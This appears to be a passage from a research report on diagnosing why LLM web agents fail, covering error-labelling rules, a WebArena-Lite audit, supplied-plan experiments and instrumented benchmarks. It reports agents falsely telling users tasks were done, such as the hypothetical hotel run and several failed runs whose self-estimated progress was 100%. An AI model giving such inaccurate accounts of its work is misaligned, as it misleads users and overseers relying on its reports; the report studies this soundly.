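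The outcome score is more useful for choosing an agent, and failures caused by captchas belong in it. For someone deciding whether to improve an agent's reasoning or its handling of pages, those failures belong with the external ones, since neither improvement would have helped. The agent still makes a reasoning error if it responds to a captcha by inventing an answer or ignoring another site that the task allows. In one AssistantBench run, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a captcha from Google. Dong, Ma and colleagues cite that run as an example of a recorded failure that should not be trusted.

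## Choosing one cause for a failed run

Many failed runs contain more than one error. To report percentages that add up to 100%, researchers have to choose one error as each run's primary label. Depending on that choice, a run with an interaction error may be counted as a reasoning error.

Suppose an agent with a budget of 25 actions has found a suitable hotel and only has to save it:

- **Step 9:** The agent clicks the heart icon, but the heart stays empty. This is an interaction error.
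- **Step 10:** The agent writes that it has saved the hotel and scrolls down to copy the address, although the screenshot shows the empty heart. This is a reasoning error.
- **Step 11:** The agent tells the user that it has saved the hotel, and stops. This is a stopping error.

Researchers use several rules for labelling such a run:

| Rule | Step chosen | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First consequential error | 9, or arguably 10 | Interaction error, or arguably reasoning error |
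| Last error | 11 | Stopping error |
| Earliest error whose repair would save the run | 9 or 10, depending on why the click failed | Interaction error or reasoning error |
| Several labels at once | 9, 10 and 11 | All three |

### First error or last error

Gan and colleagues label the first consequential error, which they define as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowers the chance of finishing within the remaining action budget. Harmless exploration does not count. In the hotel run, this error seems to be the failed click, but whether the click materially lowered the chance of finishing is debatable. The agent still had 16 actions left after step 9, and a second click might have worked. A reviewer could reasonably say that the failed click used up one action and that the first consequential error came at step 10.

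The hotel run fits their category for failed clicks, which covers clicks that change nothing and that the agent does not repair. A reviewer has to read past the click to see whether the agent repairs it before labelling it. The run also fits their definition of a premature answer, which includes answering before confirming that an action worked. A reviewer can choose between the two categories only by preferring the earliest error.

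The last error is easier to find, since a reviewer can start from the end of the trajectory. Some studies take a similar approach and label runs by how they end. *BrowserForge* (2026), a paper about running many browser sessions in parallel, labels 20% of its trajectories "scroll-only tail", meaning the run ended with at least five scrolls in a row. A script can apply that label without anyone judging what went wrong earlier.

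Neither rule necessarily picks the best error to fix. If a developer sees the label "interaction error" and improves the clicking tool, some pages will still ignore some clicks. An agent that checked the heart after clicking it would have caught this failure and many others like it.

### The error whose repair would save the run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a more formal rule. They studied teams of cooperating agents, some of which included a web-browsing agent. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with a correct action substituted at step $t$. An error is decisive if the substitution turns the failure into a success, and the label goes to the earliest decisive error:

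$$C(\tau) = \{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}, \qquad t^* = \min C(\tau)$$

Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the substituted step. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, the later actions are also corrected. Read literally, that makes the first mistake in any run decisive, however trivial, because a run with no mistakes after that point should succeed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead lets the same agents continue from the corrected step, so they can go wrong again. This version is stricter, but it may not identify any step. For example, if an agent enters the wrong dates and later fails to save the hotel, the run still fails when only one of those errors is corrected.

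For the hotel run, the label depends on why the click failed. If the agent clicked just beside the heart, a more accurate click would have saved the hotel, so the label is an interaction error. If the agent clicked on the heart and the page didn't respond, the click was already the right action and there was nothing to correct at that step. The earliest useful repair is then at step 10, where the agent could have noticed that the heart was still empty, so the label is a reasoning error.

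The definitions don't specify whether the "ideal" action depends on what the agent could see or on all the facts. Someone who knew that the heart would not respond could therefore object that the ideal action at step 9 was to save the hotel some other way. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses a language model to find critical errors, instructs the model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but went wrong anyway. This instruction favours judging the agent by what it could see, and in the hotel run it points to step 10.

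Researchers can test this rule. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edited the plan or an instruction at a suspected error and re-ran the agents from there, which rescued between 18% and 28% of failed attempts on two sets of tasks. But it also found that several edits could each rescue the same run, so "the error whose repair would save the run" may not be unique. Choosing the earliest such error is a convention for breaking ties, and that error isn't necessarily the most important.

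The rule is also awkward when an agent abandons one approach and tries another. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of Zhang, Yin and colleagues' labels and considered 14 uncertain. Nine of those 14 were for runs that contained several attempts. In one example, the agents looked for a web page first by scrolling and then by using a calendar, and each approach failed at a different point.

### Keeping several labels

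The alternative is to record every error that contributed to the failure. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, mark a step if it was wrong given what had happened so far, was not corrected later, and contributed to the failure. They do not require that correcting the step would have made the run succeed, because several errors often combine to cause a failure and annotators usually cannot replay a run from a corrected step. In 88 failed runs by a tool-using agent, they marked an average of 1.56 steps per run and a maximum of 12.

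Recording several labels for a run also preserves disagreements about what the agent should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different expectations. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will fault a different step than one who would have accepted writing code.

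However, the resulting figures are harder to use because the percentages no longer add up to 100%, and one run can outweigh several others if an annotator marks every step of a long loop. Counting each type of error at most once per run avoids the second problem. The hotel run would then add one interaction error and one reasoning error to the totals, or two reasoning errors if the study counts stopping errors separately.

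### The WebArena-Lite audit

In an audit published in October 2026, Gan and colleagues applied the first-consequential-error rule to GPT-5.5. They ran the model on all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks in four settings, with a budget of 15 or 25 actions and with or without "Guide Text". Guide Text gives written procedures for similar tasks, including details such as which report to open and which fields to fill in. It is not supposed to contain the answer.

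All four settings also used a memory module. After each action, it compared the intended effect with the observed result, then updated a summary of verified facts, obstacles and next steps. In a separate test with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the module raised the number of tasks passed from 23 to 31 under the benchmark's own scoring.

The benchmark's evaluator scored every run first, and people then reviewed the GPT-5.5 runs that it had failed. When sources of evidence conflicted, the reviewers gave them priority in this order:

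1. The state of the site and other records specific to the task
2. Screenshots from before and after each action
3. The result of executing the action
4. The agent's final answer
5. The model's own memory and analysis

The last source could never override what had happened on the site. Reviewers changed a failure to a success if, for example, the answer was correct but formatted differently, or the evaluator had missed a correct change the agent made. They did not give credit for half-finished forms or for things the agent only said it would do.

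| Budget | Guide Text | Passed by the evaluator | Passed after review | Recovered successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | No | 49 | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions | Yes | 49 | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions | No | 43 | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions | Yes | 51 | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 recorded failures (10%) were actually successes. They did not look for runs that the evaluator had wrongly passed, so the corrected success rates may be slightly too high.

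GPT-5.5 can probably achieve higher success rates than it did with this harness, since OpenAI reports a much higher WebArena-Verified score for the older GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use. A better harness would probably have prevented many of the failures in the audit, and it might have reduced some categories more than others.

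### What the guides changed

Guide Text added three successes with 15 actions and six with 25, but neither gain is statistically significant. With 25 actions, the agent solved 20 tasks only with the guides and 14 only without them ($p = 0.39$).

The 15-action results suggest that ordinary variation between runs explains many of these changes. Twenty-two of the tasks had no guide, so the two settings should have been equivalent on them, yet two of the 22 (9%) changed outcome. Of the 143 tasks with a guide, 11 (8%) changed. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so they cannot separate the effect of a guide from chance.

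They consider the number of actions stronger evidence. On the 20 tasks that the agent solved only with Guide Text, the average fell from 15.0 actions to 8.9. But this compares failed runs with successful ones, and failed runs are often longer because an agent that never finds the answer keeps looking. Seven of the 20 runs without guides used the whole budget. A fairer comparison would use tasks that the agent solved in both settings.

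One guide directed the agent to the bestseller report for January and gave it the right dates. Another, for a task about an RSS feed token, directed it to an irrelevant page about personal access tokens. The second run contains a reasoning error because the agent chose the wrong page for its task, but the obvious fix is to correct the guide.

### Progress claimed and progress verified

Gan and colleagues also followed each run with their progress measure, the share of subgoals confirmed after step $t$. Writing it as $P(t)$, they defined two further quantities:

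$$\Delta(t) = P(t) - P(t-1), \qquad \hat{P}(t) = \max_{s \le t} P(s)$$

$\Delta(t)$ is the change in progress from one step, and $\hat{P}(t)$ is the highest progress so far. If an agent saves the hotel and then unsaves it by pressing the heart again, $P$ falls but $\hat{P}$ stays at 1, which distinguishes this run from one that never saved the hotel.

The memory module also produced the agent's estimate of its own progress. Of the 102 runs that still counted as failures in the strongest setting (25 actions with Guide Text), the agent estimated at least 80% completion in 18 and 100% in seven. In some failed runs, much like the hotel run, the estimate was high despite a missing click or an unsaved form, even though the module prompted the agent after every action to check whether the intended change had occurred.

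Verified progress was lower. Gan and colleagues analysed 40 failures that had used up the action budget. The highest verified progress in each run averaged 56.2%, eight runs reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%. The seven claims of full completion, which they contrast with this zero, come from a different group of runs. The two groups may barely overlap, because an agent that believes it has finished will usually stop before it runs out of actions. The better evidence against the seven claims is that reviewers checked each one against the screenshots and the task's requirements, and all seven runs remained failures.

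### Sorting the 102 failures

The reviewers gave each of the 102 failures one of 16 labels and noted secondary problems in free text. A second reviewer looked at ambiguous cases, but the audit does not report how often reviewers agreed. The last column of the table below sorts the labels by the two-question test. That sorting and the arithmetic based on it are this report's, not Gan and colleagues'.

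| Label | Definition | Failures | Two-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | Scrolls up and down without finding anything new or changing approach | 32 | Undetermined |
| Exploration unfinished | Runs out of actions before reaching the necessary page or state | 13 | Undetermined |
| Premature answer | Answers before getting the evidence or confirming an action | 13 | Stopping error |
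| Invalid action format | Issues a command that cannot run because its name, element or parameter is invalid | 9 | Interaction error |
| Incomplete form or edit | Leaves out a required input, save, submission or confirmation | 8 | Undetermined |
| Exact action repetition | Repeats the same action in the same state | 7 | Undetermined |
| Wrong value or entity | Chooses a similar but wrong item, person, date, count or destination | 6 | Reasoning error |
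| Click without state change | Clicks without any relevant effect and does not repair it | 4 | Interaction error |
| Search repetition | Repeats or rewords searches without getting closer to usable evidence | 3 | Undetermined |
| Unsupported guess | Gives an answer that nothing it saw supports | 3 | Reasoning error |
| Navigation loop | Keeps moving between pages or going back without preserving progress | 2 | Undetermined |
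| Other execution error | Has a sound plan that fails through some other execution or interface fault | 1 | Interaction error |
| Strict answer mismatch | Completes the task, but a narrow rule rejects a valid answer | 1 across these four labels | Unspecified |
| Missing answer field | Leaves out one of several values that the task asked for | | |
| Wrong page or site | Works in the wrong project, forum, report or other location | | |
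| Completion before stopping | Reaches the right state, then continues, spoils it or fails to stop properly | | |

The totals are 14 interaction errors, 22 reasoning errors (including stopping errors), 65 undetermined failures and one unspecified failure. Leaving out the last one, the share of interaction errors lies somewhere between

$$\frac{14}{101} \approx 14\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{14 + 65}{101} \approx 78\%.$$

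By the same reasoning, the share of reasoning errors could be anywhere from 22% to 86%. Of the 36 failures with a clear label, 39% are interaction errors, but applying that figure to all failures would assume that loops and unfinished searches have the same mix of causes as wrong values and malformed commands. Nothing in the audit supports that assumption.

Even the clear labels require some judgment. An invalid command counts as an interaction error only if the agent was trying to do the right thing. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* describes an agent that suggested scrolling in its reasoning but did not follow the required command format, so the harness executed "None". In one of Gan and colleagues' runs, the agent found the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport within four steps but could not write a valid final command. Both agents failed to turn a decision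 into a command that the harness accepted. If the first agent had been trying to scroll the wrong page, the invalid command would have been a second problem on top of a reasoning error.

The cause of failures labeled as incomplete forms is undetermined because the label describes only what was missing at the end. One agent, asked to produce a sales report for February, entered the right dates but stopped without running the report. This looks like a stopping error, but an agent that pressed the button to run the report five times without effect would leave the same incomplete report.

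### Why loops are hard to place

The four loop labels (scroll oscillation, exact repetition, search repetition and navigation loop) account for 44 of the 65 undetermined failures. To classify a loop, a reviewer has to know both why the first attempt failed and why the agent kept repeating it. These two causes can be different types of error.

In some loops, the agent repeats a sensible action that never reaches its target. *WebFovea* describes a harness that placed every click at three quarters of the intended coordinates, so the agent kept clicking the wrong spot. On 24 tasks, a version that corrected the coordinates raised successes from 8 to 20 and cut the share of runs reaching the step limit from 67% to 4%. That version included other changes too, but the misplaced clicks had caused the loops. A reviewer who saw only the repeated clicks could easily have concluded that the model was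 stuck.

Search loops can have similarly hidden causes. In 15 of 305 runs of the same agent, the model added stray formatting markers to its output, and the harness typed them into search boxes. In one of these runs, a data portal's filter found nothing because it searched for the marker as well as the intended words. The agent's plan to search was sound, and it eventually identified the problem, but it kept producing the marker until it ran out of steps.

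Researchers disagree about why agents keep repeating actions that don't work. In *BrowserForge*, unproductive repetition accounts for 71% of trajectories, which the paper attributes to "a missing feedback signal rather than a missing skill". *WebFovea* tested one form of feedback on ten tasks where the agent was looping. After each ineffective action, the harness gave the model a note reporting "no detectable change". The model acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but repeated the actions anyway, and it still solved none of the tasks. The test was small and used only one model, but it counts against the idea that agents loop only because they aren't told that an action has failed.

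An agent may also repeat an action because it no longer has a record of its earlier attempt. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a repeated action that returns the same observation as before. They took 300 histories from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tool-calling tasks and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

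A repeated action is a reasoning error only if the agent had the information it needed. If the harness cut the earlier attempt from the history, the harness may have caused the repetition. But missing history does not explain every loop. Chen and colleagues found that one model looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history.

To place the undetermined failures, a reviewer would therefore need to know what happened on the page and what the model received as input. The following checks would settle many of them:

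| Label | What to check | Points to a reasoning error | Points to an interaction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | Every view the agent received | The target appeared and the agent passed over it | The page did not move, or a control that should have revealed the target did not work |
| Exploration unfinished | How the agent spent its actions | It explored irrelevant pages | It lost most of its actions to failed clicks or commands |
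| Incomplete form or edit | Whether the agent attempted the missing step | It never tried | It tried, and nothing happened |
| Exact action repetition | The effect of the first attempt, and whether the agent's input still recorded it | The first attempt worked, or the action was wrong for the task | The action was right but had no effect |
| Search repetition | The text that arrived in the search box | The site received an unhelpful query as written | The text arrived garbled |
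| Navigation loop | Where each link led | The links worked, but the agent chose badly | The links did not open the pages they named |

Jiang and colleagues' distinction between overlooking information and never gathering it would also help classify failures that involve unfinished exploration. If an agent had already seen the information it needed, it made a reasoning error, no matter how much of the site it left unexplored.

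Gan and colleagues stored much of this evidence, so a second review of the same runs could probably narrow the range considerably. Automatic records of page changes would also help. *WebFovea* compares the address, title, scroll position, amount of text and several other properties before and after each action. These records can be wrong, though. An early version checked only the main page, so it reported no change after a click inside an embedded frame, which led the agent to abandon an action that had worked. Repetition alone doesn't prove an error either. The harness originally allowed only ten consecutive scrolls, and this limit ended a run in which the agent was properly reading a long table.

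Some loops still contain both types of error. Suppose a page ignores a correct click and the agent repeats it 15 times, although its history shows that every attempt failed and another button would have worked. Under the first-consequential-error rule, a reviewer could choose the first click and call the run an interaction error. For repeated searches, Yeh and colleagues instead treat the first unsuccessful attempt as legitimate exploration and count only the repeats as errors. Applied to clicks, their rule would make the same run a reasoning error.

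## Measuring execution by supplying a correct plan

Hand labelling leaves the cause of many failed runs undetermined. Researchers can partly address this by giving the agent a correct plan for the task, such as "search for hotels, set the dates, filter by price, save a result", and letting it carry out the steps. If the agent still fails, the high-level plan should not be the reason.

Let $S_{\text{own}}$ be the success rate when the agent follows its own plans and $S_{\text{given}}$ the rate when it follows the correct ones. Then

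$$\text{cost of bad planning} \approx S_{\text{given}} - S_{\text{own}}, \qquad \text{execution failures} \le 1 - S_{\text{given}}.$$

The second quantity is only an upper bound because some of the remaining failures have causes outside the agent, such as a captcha that blocks it even when its plan is correct.

Both quantities also depend on how detailed the plan is. An agent given a plan that lists every click has little to do except find the right elements, but with a one-line plan it still has to make nearly all the decisions. Gan and colleagues' Guide Text is relatively detailed.

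### Three layers on 104 live tasks

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, ran this experiment on the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live, which cover 69 real websites according to *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). They divided the agent's work into three layers:

- In planning, the model reads the task and the site's homepage and writes a list of subgoals.
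- In execution, the model chooses browser actions for one subgoal at a time, and a second model call checks whether the subgoal has been achieved.
- In replanning, which happens if a subgoal keeps failing, the model either continues from the last completed subgoal or writes a new plan from scratch. The study allowed one round of this.

GPT-5 nano drafted the "human" plans by turning Mind2Web-Live's key nodes into readable subgoals. Key nodes are intermediate states that experts marked as necessary for each task. Aghzal and colleagues then checked and corrected the drafts by hand. One draft step was to "decide" whether the agent was searching for a PlayStation 5 digital edition, and they changed it to an instruction to search for one.

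The models wrote their own plans in two notations, ordinary language and PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). PDDL is a formal language in which each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A PDDL-style plan for finding the cheapest red t-shirt is `(search "red t-shirt")`, `(filter_by_price "low")`, `(select_top_result)`. The model wrote the preconditions and effects after the plan and was instructed to make them fit it, so they give little assurance that the plan would work on the site.

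### How closely the models' plans matched the human ones

GPT-5 nano also did the judging. It compared its own plans with the human plans step by step:

| Measure | What it counts | Natural language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | Human steps that correspond to one step in the model's plan | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Partial | Human steps that the model's plan covers only in part | 5.7% | 7.4% |
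| Decomposed | Human steps that the model's plan splits into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Missing | Human steps absent from the model's plan | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Unmatched | Steps in the model's plan with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The first four rows are shares of the human steps and add up to 100%. The last row is a share of the model's own steps.

GPT-5 nano rarely left out a step, but it added many extra ones. Its natural-language plans averaged 5.51 subgoals and its PDDL plans 4.39, compared with 3.04 for the human plans. PDDL also brought the other two models closer to the human plans, raising perfect matches from 54.9% to 66.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 61.4% to 64.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

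A plan that differs from the human one is not necessarily worse. When GPT-5 nano split a human step into smaller ones, the split made a previously unachievable subgoal achievable in 68% of cases for natural language plans and 73% for PDDL plans. Some human plans were evidently too coarse for the agent to follow, so a failure with a human plan can still be partly due to the plan.

The human plans also contain information that the models lacked. For one task, the human plan searches for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, while both of the model's plans have only "before 2015". The year 1992 presumably came from the site's filter, which a model planning from the homepage had not seen. The gain from supplying a human plan therefore reflects knowledge of the website as well as better planning.

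*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* describes the same disadvantage in an agent that writes its whole plan before it starts. A person using a map site sees that the travel mode is not set to walking and changes it, but an agent planning in advance has no reason to include that step. The agent that planned in advance averaged 20.21 steps per WebArena task, compared with 7.92 for people and 15.02 for an agent that chose one step at a time.

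### Success with the human plans

Even with human plans, all three models failed most of the tasks:

| | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with human plans | 36.4% | 29.2% | 17.3% |
| Failures remaining | 63.6% | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| Redundant actions (valid, but nothing on the page changed), as a share of all actions | 34.2% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
| Failures caused by repeating one action more than three times | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
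| Direct web addresses that led nowhere, as a share of those tried | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |

(The text of the study gives Haiku's redundant actions as 25.6%. The first two success rates also do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 104, so a few tasks may have dropped out.)

GPT-5 nano did worse with its own natural-language plans than with the human plans, but only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans. The estimated effect of bad planning is therefore larger for natural language than for PDDL, even though the same model wrote both sets of plans. With about 100 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the human plans may have had no real advantage over the PDDL ones.

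PDDL may also have helped for a reason unrelated to plan quality. The model that checked the subgoals received a written list of preconditions and effects for PDDL plans but not for natural-language plans.

GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal of the human plan in 38.5% of tasks, close to its 36.4% success rate. This suggests that the plans usually worked when the agent followed them. If the plans had often been wrong, many runs would have completed every subgoal and still failed the task.

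GPT-5 nano judged the runs behind both figures, including those of the other two models. Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 of its verdicts on subgoals and agreed with 41 (82%), then reviewed 50 on whole tasks and agreed with 43 (86%). They do not report whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. If it was wrong about 14% of tasks and always in the same direction, the true success rate could be as low as 22% or as high as 50%. At least half of the tasks would still have failed, so this part of the result is fairly reliable.

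The verdicts on subgoals also determine what the agent does next. A wrong verdict makes it either move on with a step unfinished or redo finished work. If each of three checks is right 82% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right in $0.82^3 \approx 55\%$ of runs. Some failures that look like poor execution may therefore have begun with a wrong verdict on a subgoal, which is a reasoning error.

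The choice of models limits how far the results apply to current agents. All three are small, inexpensive models from 2025 that received each page as text, without screenshots. GPT-5.4 scores much higher on Online-Mind2Web, so it has far fewer failures to attribute to planning or execution.

### Decisions inside execution

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is "the dominant bottleneck" and recommend better grounding. But what they call execution covers much more than grounding or interaction errors, because the model still has to choose the actions within each subgoal. GPT-5 nano took about seven actions to carry out a human plan with three subgoals, or two to three actions per subgoal.

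Several of their examples of failed execution are bad choices. One agent had to filter for the "Safety department" but pressed a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. Another left ESPN's website and took the information from Wikipedia. A third entered a ZIP code and assumed the search had worked without checking the result. All three are reasoning errors under the definitions used here, if the page showed the agent enough to choose correctly.

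A run on the Six Flags website contains both kinds of error. The agent was following a PDDL plan to find deals for the Great Escape park. For the subgoal of selecting the park, it searched Google and opened the deals for Great Adventure, a different Six Flags park. That was a reasoning error. It then went to a list of parks and tried to choose Great Escape from a menu, but the command failed. It clicked the menu and tried the same command, then repeated both steps once more without success. The failed selection looks like an interaction error, but repeating it is at least partly a reasoning error, because the agent could see that the command had failed. The three-layer scheme counts everything after the plan as execution.

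The figures for redundant actions also mix causes. They include correct clicks that the page ignored, clicks that had no purpose, and possibly some useful actions, such as the agents' command for storing information from a page, which leaves the page unchanged by design.

A test from Cai and colleagues' work on phone agents could separate some of these cases. For each step $i$, a program asks whether the step can be judged at all ($J_i$), whether the written plan for that step matches a reference action ($T_i$), whether the action taken was correct ($A_i$), and whether that action was compatible with the written plan ($C_i$). It flags the step if

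$$J_i = 1, \quad T_i = 1, \quad A_i = 0, \quad C_i = 0,$$

which means that the agent wrote down the right action and then did something else. To find the written plan, the program searches the last four sentences of the agent's reasoning, starting from the end, for a single immediate action. An action counts as compatible if it has the same type and the same text or direction, and if any click lands within one unit of the planned position on a grid numbered 0 to 999.

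Applying the test to web agents would separate some interaction errors from the broad category of execution. However, it requires a reference action for every step, which is hard to provide on live sites where several routes may work. It also skips the final step of a run, so it cannot detect when an agent stops too early.

### The same model with three command formats

Aghzal and colleagues also changed how the agent issued its commands. They counted a command as invalid if it targeted something that was not on the page:

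| Format | What the model writes | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Action object | The full command, including a description of the target element | 34.0% |
| Action ID | The number of an action from a list of those available on the page | 2.0% |
| Expanded | A command from a larger set, including searching Google and going straight to an address | 3.0% |

The model and the tasks were the same, so the format caused most of the invalid actions in the first row. Someone who labelled only those runs would have overestimated how many interaction errors came from the model.

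However, the 36.4% success rate comes from runs with the expanded format, where invalid actions were already rare. Fixing the remaining 3% could not have prevented most of the failures.

When the model was unsure what to do, it tended to invent an element in the first format, pick an arbitrary action in the second, and search Google or guess an address in the third. Naming an element that does not exist is an interaction error if the intended step is right, while picking an arbitrary button from a list is a reasoning error, even though the command is valid. Changing the format can therefore move failures from one category to the other without making the agent better at the task.

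In the expanded format, the prompt restricts the agent to a Google search or a direct web address whenever it has no earlier actions on record. Aghzal and colleagues found that 16.7% of GPT-5 nano's actions took place outside the required website, which they attribute to the model falling back on searches and direct addresses when stuck. But the prompt may explain much of this figure, since one such search in a run of seven actions would account for 14% of them.

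The prompt also forbids the agent from repeating its previous action. A stuck agent may alternate between two actions instead, as in the Six Flags run, so agents were probably stuck more often than the repetition figures show.

### What one round of replanning changed

A single round of replanning substantially improved GPT-5 nano's success rate and the share of subgoals it completed. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little.

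The new plans were less like the human plans. Perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for natural language plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may come from the instructions, which told the model to list only the remaining steps if it continued an existing plan. Steps the agent had already completed could then have counted as missing.

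The agent did better with plans that were less similar to the human plan, so similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of a plan's usefulness. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the new plans were easier to carry out because the agent had explored the site by then. If so, planning without enough information caused some of the first-round failures, even though they appeared during execution.

The agent also got a second chance, which could have raised its success rate without any improvement in the plan. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, show how much extra attempts can matter. In their experiment, one model wrote a plan from the task and a first screenshot, and another model, or a second copy of the same one, carried it out. They ran each task five times with a fresh plan and no feedback from earlier attempts, and split the success rate into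 two factors:

$$\text{success rate} = \underbrace{\text{achievement rate}}_{\text{share of tasks solved at least once}} \times \underbrace{\text{consistency}}_{\text{share of runs that succeed on those tasks}}$$

For Aghzal and colleagues' best pair of models, the achievement rate was 10.7% and the consistency was 47%, which gives a success rate of about 5.0%. Five attempts therefore solved about twice as many tasks as one attempt would on average. To measure the benefit of replanning, they would need to compare replanning with a second attempt that used either the old plan or a new plan written without feedback.

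### Is planning or execution the bottleneck?

The supplied-plan method tends to make execution look like the larger problem. Suppose an agent's plan is good enough with probability $a$, the agent carries out a good plan successfully with probability $b$, and the two are independent. Ignoring external failures,

$$S_{\text{own}} = ab, \qquad S_{\text{given}} = b, \qquad S_{\text{given}} - S_{\text{own}} = b(1-a).$$

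If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, planning and execution are equally unreliable. Supplying a correct plan then raises success from 25% to 50%. Because this gain is 25 points and 50% of runs still fail, execution seems to cause twice as many failures as planning. Supplying perfect execution instead would produce the same numbers, but planning would seem to cause twice as many failures as execution.

GPT-5 nano still failed on 63.6% of tasks when given human plans, so those plans could not have raised its success rate by more than 36.4 points, even if its own plans had never worked. A fairer estimate of planning quality is the ratio $S_{\text{own}}/S_{\text{given}}$, which equals $a$ under these assumptions. This ratio is close to 1 for the PDDL plans, so the study supports the view that planning in PDDL was not GPT-5 nano's main problem. But the ratio measures planning only on tasks that the agent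 could execute, which were probably the easier ones.

In *From Grounding to Planning*, Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) tested planning and grounding separately using Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded browsing. They reached the opposite conclusion, that planning was the main source of poor performance. They found that grounding was not a significant bottleneck and that existing techniques could handle it.

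The two studies use different models and data, and they also divide the agent's work differently. In the study that divides it only into planning and grounding, choosing the next action presumably counts as planning, whereas Aghzal and colleagues count it as execution once the agent has a list of subgoals. An agent that has the right subgoal but chooses the wrong button would therefore support both studies' conclusions. Both results are compatible with agents that make many bad local decisions and comparatively few errors in locating elements.

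Zambrano and colleagues' experiment allows a more symmetrical comparison, because they tried every pairing of three models as planner and executor. They used 158 difficult WebArena tasks, which a simpler agent had failed in all 25 attempts with five different models. The table gives the share of tasks that each pair solved at least once in five runs, averaged over four ways of writing the plan:

| Executor | Plans by GPT-4.1 mini | Plans by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Plans by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
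|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| Average | 6.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | |

Changing the executor moved the average by up to 3.4 points. Changing the planner moved it by about one point, which is fewer than two tasks, so the planners may not differ. Gemini was the best executor with every planner's plans, which is better evidence that the executor mattered.

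The plan's format also affected the results, though not consistently. When Gemini carried out Qwen's plans, it solved 8.9% of tasks if the plan was a numbered list or a narrative and 4.4% if it was pseudocode. With its own plans, Gemini did better with pseudocode (8.2%) than with a numbered list (5.7%).

None of these plans was known to be correct, and all three models may have made similar planning mistakes. In that case, swapping planners would change little, even if a correct plan would have helped a lot. The executors again made their own local decisions, so Gemini's advantage may come from choosing better actions as much as from carrying them out more reliably.

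A fuller experiment would test the same agent in four conditions, combining either its own plan or a correct one with either its own actions or a correct sequence of actions for each subgoal. Correct sequences are hard to prepare for live websites because the sites change. This is easier for purpose-built sites like those in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), where every task comes with a shortest working sequence that researchers can use to find the stage at which a run went wrong.

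## Measuring where runs go wrong on instrumented websites

Researchers who build their own websites can record what every click does, because they control the code behind the page. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes WebStep, a benchmark built this way. It has 1,800 tasks and ten self-hosted sites modelled on sites such as Gmail, Amazon, GitHub and Slack. A program works out the stage at which each run failed, so nobody has to label runs by hand or ask a language model to judge them.

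### From clicks to events

Each WebStep site runs on a formal model of its own behaviour. The record of a run is a sequence of states and events:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the agent's position in the interface, including the current page, search terms and filters, and the information the site has shown so far, such as a product's price or seller. The event $a_t$ is a meaningful step, such as searching or opening a product, not a single click. The rule $\mathcal{T}$ is deterministic, so the same event in the same state always has the same result.

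When the agent clicks on the search box, types "fiction" and presses Enter, the page passes this to the site's model, which records one event, `Search("fiction")`, works out the new state and redraws the page. The record is exact because the page only displays the model's state. However, a failed attempt usually leaves no event. If the agent clicks just beside a star button, the click appears in the raw list of mouse actions but not in the sequence of events.

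*WebPageBench* also uses event logs, but mainly to decide whether a run succeeded. A task passes only if the log contains every required event with the right values. The benchmark separately records whether the agent declared itself finished. One set-up declared itself finished on every task but passed only 59% of them. Some of its false claims were presumably stopping errors, and others could have followed from a wrong value that the agent never noticed.

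### Tasks with one right answer

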